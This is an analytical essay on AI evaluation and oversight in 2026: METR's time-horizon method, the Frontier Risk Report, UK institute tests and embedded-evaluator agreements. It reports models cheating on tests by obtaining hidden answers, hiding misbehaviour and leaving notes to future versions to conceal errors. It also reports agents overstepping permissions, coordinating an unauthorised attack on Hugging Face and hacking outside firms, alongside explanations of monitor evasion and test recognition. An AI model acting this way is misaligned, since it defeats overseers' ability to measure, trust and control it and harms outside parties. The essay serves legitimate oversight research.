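In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Tech Policy Press), Hatheway (2026) argues that CAISI isn't independent of the industry, even if its tests are rigorous. It relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also thinks that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that intelligence agencies would neglect concerns such as privacy. She would prefer funding for a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources,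 that would publish their methods and results.

*Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), from BBB National Programs, similarly says that voluntary review helps officials and companies understand risks, while accountability usually also needs standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs has a stake in the question because it runs self-regulation schemes for industry.

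Private evaluators have a better record than CAISI of publishing their findings. METR regularly publishes its reports on models and its reviews of developers' safety arguments, while the public has seen far less of what CAISI's evaluations found. Readers can examine and dispute METR's published reasoning about a model, which they can't do with a classified score.

Scholl's prediction, however, is about verifiers that would compete to sell developers a certificate they need by law. METR doesn't do this, so its record doesn't refute him. No such market exists yet for frontier AI, so his prediction is untested. Compulsory government review is also untested.

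### What a public record would settle

Publishing a record of government tests and what followed from them could narrow much of this dispute. Each entry could include the model, the dates and subjects of the tests, whether the safeguards were on, a short summary of the findings, any changes the testers asked for and what the developer did. Officials could delay an entry until the developer had fixed a flaw, and leave out the test questions and anything that would help an attacker.

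The case for classified testing would be much stronger if the record showed government testers repeatedly finding dangers that good private evaluators had missed in the same models. If both groups found roughly the same dangers, Congress might do better to pay for more private testing and publish the results.

The record would also help to show whether the government needs a power to block releases. If developers usually fixed serious problems when CAISI pointed them out, that would be evidence for voluntary agreements. A few releases that went ahead over the testers' objections would be strong evidence for Gottheimer's bill. And if officials restricted one company's model but not another's with the same results, the record would make it much harder for them to deny favouritism.

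Scholl's prediction can be tested only if private verifiers publish their verdicts on the same models. He would look right if paid verifiers kept clearing models in which government testers found serious problems, especially if developers then moved their business to the most lenient verifiers.

Fable would be a good first entry. The government could say what its testers concluded before 9 June, whether the jailbreak was new to them, and which of Anthropic's changes led Commerce to withdraw the controls.

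## Whether outside tests can find dangerous capabilities and behaviour

Voluntary access, licensed verifiers and an NSA review would all be of little use if outsiders with access to a model couldn't tell whether it was dangerous. They can often show that a model is dangerous. For example, a tester who watches a model break into a well-defended system knows it has that ability. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability, or won't misuse one it has, because the tester has to infer this from what the model didn't do in tests.

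### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided. It rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so METR has to test people as well as models.

For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job, because the contractors know as little of the background as a new employee would. When a task lacks reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

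The model attempts each task six times. METR searches the attempts for cheating, using both software and human reviewers, and then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The curve has roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, which is why METR calls h the 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing an eight-hour one.

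The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies from task to task, so it isn't even for every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

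The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't show reliable performance. This is a good objection to the claim that a model can replace an engineer, but a weaker one to the claim that it can help a criminal, who can try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. The GPT-5 results suggest that attempts at the same task aren't independent, so trying again would help less than that, but a hacker may have many targets and need to succeed against only one.

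In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human sample is very small and biased, and that its tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself has listed: all of them can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources. Research summarised in METR's *Notes* supports part of his criticism. It found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

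These objections matter less for hacking than for some other dangers. Breaking into a real computer system, like passing a test, gives a clear signal of success, so a well-specified hacking task may resemble the real thing fairly closely. Running an AI research programme or planning a long deception gives no such signal.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but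 the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

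| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest estimate is close to that for Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

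No way of scoring a run in which a model cheats is simply correct. Counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model, which might also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. And if the question is whether a model can get around the controls people put on it, successful cheating is itself evidence of a dangerous ability.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own test provided little evidence for it. The time horizon was too uncertain to show whether OpenAI's scores were misleading.

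### Measurement since then

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with just five tasks over 10 business days. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

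Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

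Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI claims, welcomed the move to more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Longer tasks solve the problem of running out of hard ones, but measuring how long people take to do them requires a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on a 200-hour task takes 600 hours, and doing this for 30 tasks would take about nine working years. Evaluators will therefore probably rely more on estimates of how long people would take, which adds another source of error. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, who are slower than automatic scoring and may disagree.

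### Test scores and real work

Developers' internal records offer a check on these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run trained models.

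Models have therefore been improving quickly at real research, but from a much lower level than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The task lengths he derived from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Those ratios are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's direct measurements, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The human times also differ, because METR's contractors start without background knowledge and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about three or four times, which is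 large enough to mislead someone who reads a 16-hour horizon as two days of an AI researcher's work.

A time horizon probably overstates how much of AI research a model can take over, but that doesn't mean capability tests overstate every danger. OpenAI's records cover research tasks and contain no information about how often the same agents would succeed in breaking into a bank.

### What the Frontier Risk Report found

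Whether a model could do harm and whether it would are separate questions. METR's Frontier Risk Report tried to answer both for the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It focused on "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start one, whether they would try, and whether the companies' defences would stop them.

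According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the capability tests included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The companies also told METR how they used agents. When progress was easy to verify, as in finding software vulnerabilities, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

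METR judged whether agents would misbehave mostly from past incidents. It collected these from published reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent exceeded its permissions and how much it tried to hide this. METR gave little weight to benchmarks for bad tendencies or artificial demonstrations of them. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

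METR also studied the monitors that companies use to catch misbehaving agents. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models still have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read it, so METR thought this kind of evasion would be very difficult for current models.

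METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This is stronger evidence than a test of one model before its release, because METR looked at what agents could do, what they had done and what would have stopped them. The evidence is weakest on past incidents, because the companies could share only those they had noticed.

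### UK tests and the Hugging Face investigation

The UK AI Security Institute found that an agent took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could reasonably be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Even 4% would be alarming in a product that people use millions of times a day, although a test designed to tempt an agent will produce more unauthorised actions than ordinary work does.

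The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a complete simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters turned off. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, The Next Web reported in September. These figures don't predict how often the public version of Astra would attack someone, since that version has its filters on and refuses advanced hacking requests. They are more useful for comparing the two models. If the conditions were the same for both, Astra was over four times as likely to go beyond its instructions and do serious damage in the simulation.

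OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

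The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), an article published before METR's report, said that the models had hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't deter agents that are trying to learn how the scoring works.

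The incident fits METR's findings from the spring reasonably well. The agents overstepped their limits while pursuing a task, and investigators who looked into it after the damage could reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI had started the agents deliberately, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, but nobody had authorised them to collaborate. However, METR's report was a general warning, and nobody used it to predict that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack on another company.

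Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't cheat to advance any long-term goal beyond the task they were given. METR's incident record supports his view. This is some reassurance about the risk of a planned takeover, but cheating on a task can still harm others, as it did when AI broke into a company's systems for the sake of a test score.

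### How little a clean result can prove

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times in situations where it could do something seriously harmful, and it never does. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails in no more than about 1% of such situations.

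At a failure rate of 1%, the model would fail 10,000 times in a million similar situations. The real number might be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. A model with a rarer fault, one that appears once in 10,000 uses, would pass all 300 runs about 97% of the time and still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

As a rule of thumb, if a model completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. An evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure to bring that limit down to one in a million. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks.

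Evaluators can do better than random sampling by searching for the conditions most likely to make a model fail. If experts spend weeks trying to provoke an attack and can't, that is more reassuring than 300 ordinary conversations without one. But evaluators can't then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of attempts, because the result depends on the experts' skill and what they thought to try.

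### Models that recognise the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness might follow the rules only because it expects someone to be checking.

Suppose that the model in the last example recognised 270 of its 300 runs as tests and behaved well in those for that reason. Only the other 30 would provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and 30 clean runs give an upper limit of almost 10%, ten times higher than before. If the model recognised all 300, the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The evaluator usually doesn't know which case applies.

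Recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment evaluations from capability evaluations, according to a note that Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor published with METR on 16 November 2026. They used AI agents to investigate how models recognise tests, across 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Often a model noticed that the environment looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, a temptation planted to see whether it would misbehave. A model that can tell the two kinds apart could be on its best behaviour in alignment tests while still showing its full ability in capability tests.

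Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions a test, and research from 2025 gives some support for this approach. In August, Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa of METR found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to hide what they were doing from monitors. In October, METR researchers found that monitors caught hidden work more easily when the work was difficult. But METR pointed out that month, in its review of Anthropic's risk report, that recognising a test may take very little thought, so monitors may miss it.

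Models may also be able to learn to control their written reasoning. In April 2026, METR researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about that reasoning. On tasks different from those in the training, the average share of cases in which the models followed such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had told METR that the model had tried to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found the overall picture somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional test before release can't determine whether this has happened, because doing so would require deep access to the company's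 internal systems.

A bad result on a safety test shows that something is wrong, but a good result might mean either that the model is safe or that it has become better at passing. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they don't believe anyone is watching. Recognising a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous, because it might attack a target that it knows isn't real. Some of Astra's simulated attacks could have happened for that reason. But models can be wrong about what is real, so one that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could still attack a real one.

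### Tests that harm outsiders

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into three outside companies during misconfigured tests run with Irregular, the security evaluator. Freedman and Hadfield blame a contractor's mistake, which gave the models a live internet connection. The models stole data in one break-in and planted malware in another. Nobody detected the breaches for months, until OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records.

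Testing a model for dangerous abilities can harm people, including those with no connection to the developer or the evaluator. More testing means more chances for a harmful mistake. Hacking tests are especially risky because the evaluator asks a capable model to attack computer systems, often with the model's usual safeguards removed.

Good containment also conflicts with the need for realism. If a test environment has no real websites, users or outside connection, a model can more easily recognise that it is fake. Connecting the environment to real services makes it more convincing, but the model could then harm those services. A detailed replica of the internet avoids some of this trade-off, but it is expensive to build and the model may still notice gaps.

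METR is experimenting with a monitor that examines each action an agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones. In September its researchers set out the conditions for the monitor to work, the evidence that each condition holds, and the remaining gaps. The monitor would have to recognise a harmful action in time, and an evaluator would have to set it up correctly. The tests run with Irregular failed at something more basic, which suggests that evaluators also need ordinary engineering checks. Someone other than the test's builder could verify that the test has no route to the internet, and the evaluator could watch for unexpected connections during the runs.

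Freedman and Hadfield use these incidents to argue for licensed verifiers, since the public knows about the breaches only because the companies disclosed them. But the incidents also show that outside testers can make serious mistakes, so a licensing scheme would need rules on how verifiers contain their tests as well as on what they look for.

### Checking predictions against what happens

Evaluators could check how well their tests work by making predictions and comparing them with what models later do. They now typically report that a model has some ability or tendency, and perhaps that the risk is low. Readers can't easily tell a year later whether that was right.

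A better report would include specific forecasts. Before a release, an evaluator could estimate how many times per million agent sessions the model would access a system without permission, how often it would conceal a failure from its user, and how often people would get past its safeguards to get help with a serious crime. The evaluator and developer would agree in advance on what counts as each kind of event. Three months later, the evaluator would examine a random sample of session records and compare the rates with the forecast. If evaluators who predicted 10 events per million usually found about 10, their tests would deserve much more trust, but if they usually found 200, everyone should discount their next favourable result.

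The records would have to include events that nobody noticed when they happened. Anthropic's undetected breaches show how badly a count of reported incidents can mislead. Evaluators could estimate how many events the monitors miss by planting harmless imitations of misconduct in the records and counting how many are caught. If the monitors caught 60 of 100 imitations and also found 12 real events, the true number would be about 20, provided that real misconduct was about as easy to spot as the imitations. It would be harder to spot if a model concealed it well, so the evaluators would also need some imitations that are hard to detect.

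The same check could be applied to capability tests. An evaluator might use its benchmarks to predict what share of four-hour research tasks a new model would complete at the company that developed it. OpenAI already publishes figures of this kind, though it estimates task length and success itself. Other records are harder to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

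Comparing test predictions with observed failure rates would work well for common failures but badly for catastrophes, which are too rare to produce a useful rate. Evaluators would instead have to forecast smaller events that might precede a catastrophe, such as agents coordinating without permission or disabling a monitor. Nobody knows how closely the frequency of those events tracks the chance of a disaster, but evaluators could at least learn whether their tests predict the smaller events. If a test can't predict how often agents break into other people's systems, there is little reason to trust its predictions about much worse behaviour.

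## What evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Evaluators can check their predictions against a company's records only if the company lets them read those records, and they can warn the public about their findings only if their contracts let them publish. These permissions vary widely, even at a single company. Since October 2026, METR has had office space at Anthropic and the right to publish without approval. SecureBio, which reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

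### What each step of access adds

At a minimum, an evaluator has the same access as any customer and can query the finished model and read what the developer has published about it. Most outside assessments worked this way as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator with this access can show, for example, that the public version of a model will help with a cyberattack. It usually can't tell whether the developer ran the same test and got a worse result, because public documents rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. It also can't start testing until the model has been released.

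Access before release solves the timing problem. If the developer also supplies the model's written reasoning, the evaluator has a better chance of telling whether a model that failed a task couldn't do it or didn't try. METR had access to this reasoning when it tested internal models at four companies for the Frontier Risk Report. But a test of an unreleased model still covers only one model, usually for a short time, and evaluators learn little from it about how the company will use that model.

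Internal documents let an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its internal assessments. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

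The difference affected a judgement about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, but someone who read only that sentence would probably have been more confident than Anthropic's own staff that the factor was still below two.

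But documents are still the company's account of itself. Evaluators with an employee's access can also watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. They can then draw conclusions about the company as well as its models, and might find, for instance, that the company skips a safety check described in its risk report when a launch is near.

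Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit's readers have to take on trust. At the first level, AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. They call this the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the organisation. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

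The paper that proposes the AAL scale says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. An evaluator with a desk at the company and a company laptop can't rule that out, because a developer that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of the systems the evaluator can search. Deep access does make such deception harder, since more employees would have to take part in it.

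Continuing access also helps evaluators tell when their conclusions are out of date. A model, the software around it and the way people use it can all change within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An evaluator who had access only for a single visit may not know that this has happened.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its system on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

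Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. Those in the third also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second.

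METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It has also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

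METR still may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification but limits what METR can conclude. Customers have a right to privacy, but their sessions are the best record of how often a released model misbehaves, so METR would need Anthropic to supply anonymised samples or run searches on its behalf. Legal advice needs to be confidential, but some of it may concern how serious an incident was.

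The exclusion of architecture, the basic design of a model, could become the most important one. In its spring report, METR took some comfort from monitors' ability to read a model's reasoning on hard problems. A new architecture might let a model do much more of that reasoning without writing it down. METR could test the model for signs of this, but it would have to rely on Anthropic to say whether the architecture had changed.

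Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. These objections are most effective if METR makes them rarely. A statement that Anthropic had removed the one figure likely to change a reader's mind would be embarrassing, but readers might stop noticing such complaints if every report contained one.

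The other partnerships offer much less. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. That prospect could make SecureBio reluctant to annoy the company in the meantime. The arrangement with Faculty is at an early stage.

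Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but pointed out that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". The team would have to read internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own tests, and Krell expects it to spend most of its capacity keeping up. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, mainly because companies rarely volunteer this kind of access.

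### OpenAI's four agreements

Under its agreements of 16 November, OpenAI gives each assessor the resources it considers necessary for an agreed assessment of particular questions. These may include checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), source code, training data and conversations with researchers.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcement: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests don't provoke models to do so, models haven't tried to do so during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

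The claim about training is especially hard to check from outside. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had previously disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing the finished model might notice that it hid errors but would have to guess why. Apollo will have results from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They include the rewards and any available written reasoning, so Apollo could find out whether the model earned higher rewards when it concealed a mistake.

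METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and testing. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

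Transluce's review will cover the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Goodfire's interpretability work for OpenAI's researchers looks a lot like contract work.

METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot at OpenAI from July to August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents but agreed to publish only a broad summary, without the right to disclose redactions.

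Under their agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to OpenAI's intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material for being unflattering.

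Under the strictest rule, Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and report it if it found one. If the logs were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

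This rule gives OpenAI the most control when an employee knows something that the records don't show, although there is a reasonable case for it. The engineer might be wrong, or might be describing a test system that no real model used. It is also easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to a remark over lunch. OpenAI has legal reasons for caution too, since California's attorney general sued the company that same week over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro.

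### How the arrangements compare with the promises

Anthropic has come close to what Amodei promised in September, but only for one evaluator, METR, which has access similar to an employee's and can publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic's exclusions are narrower than OpenAI's limits on scope. If METR's six staff can follow a problem from a training run to the meeting where managers discussed it, their work could plausibly reach AAL-2.

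OpenAI's agreements don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman endorsed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI approves, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts its team.

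OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

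Both sides can be right. Data on a training run's rewards is deep access that few outsiders have ever had, but evaluators who receive it to answer an agreed question may not be free to investigate others. Apollo could do excellent work on its four claims and still not learn that the worst problem at OpenAI concerned a model outside the agreement. Because the assessments cover only selected models and periods, they are probably closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, even though some of the data is richer than most evaluators get.

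The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak thinks embedded auditing can work only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job.

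OpenAI describes the same agreements as a first phase that will lead to deeper access. Neither that answer nor the former employees' complaint about the programme shows why OpenAI dismissed them. Whatever the reason, employees who see a colleague dismissed after working closely with outside evaluators may become more guarded with them. Apollo's approval rule makes this worse, because OpenAI will know whom Apollo has asked to interview.

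### Arrangements at the five main developers

In the pilot that produced the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, including Google and Meta. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control over that version. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access for evaluations.

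As of early December, no embedded evaluator was publicly known to be working at Google, Meta or xAI, although the companies may have arrangements they haven't announced. The White House Accord, which all three signed, doesn't call for an evaluator who works inside the company.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access for six staff, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Findings without approval; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
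| Anthropic | SecureBio | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Early-stage work on model tests, safeguards and alignment, with less access than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff for six assessors over four months | Two reports after redaction; staff remarks need attestation or independent proof |
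| OpenAI | METR | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | Selected lessons; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Google | METR, in the early 2026 pilot; no embedded evaluator found | Internal models, their reasoning and some non-public evidence | METR's own conclusions; Google approved the use of non-public evidence |
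| Meta | METR, in the early 2026 pilot; no embedded evaluator found | Internal models, their reasoning and some non-public evidence | METR's own conclusions; Meta approved the use of non-public evidence |
| xAI | METR, for evaluations; no embedded evaluator found | Model access; details not found | Terms not found |

Anthropic also has the longest record of letting METR check its written arguments. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, from October 2025 to 5 November 2026. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a review of the methods behind its safety tests on gpt-oss. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This gave readers a second opinion on whether Anthropic had redacted too much.

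### METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration

On 5 November METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The estimate is the best example so far of what evaluators can learn from deep access and how little of it may reach the public. The speedup matters because AI systems that greatly accelerate their own development could acquire dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

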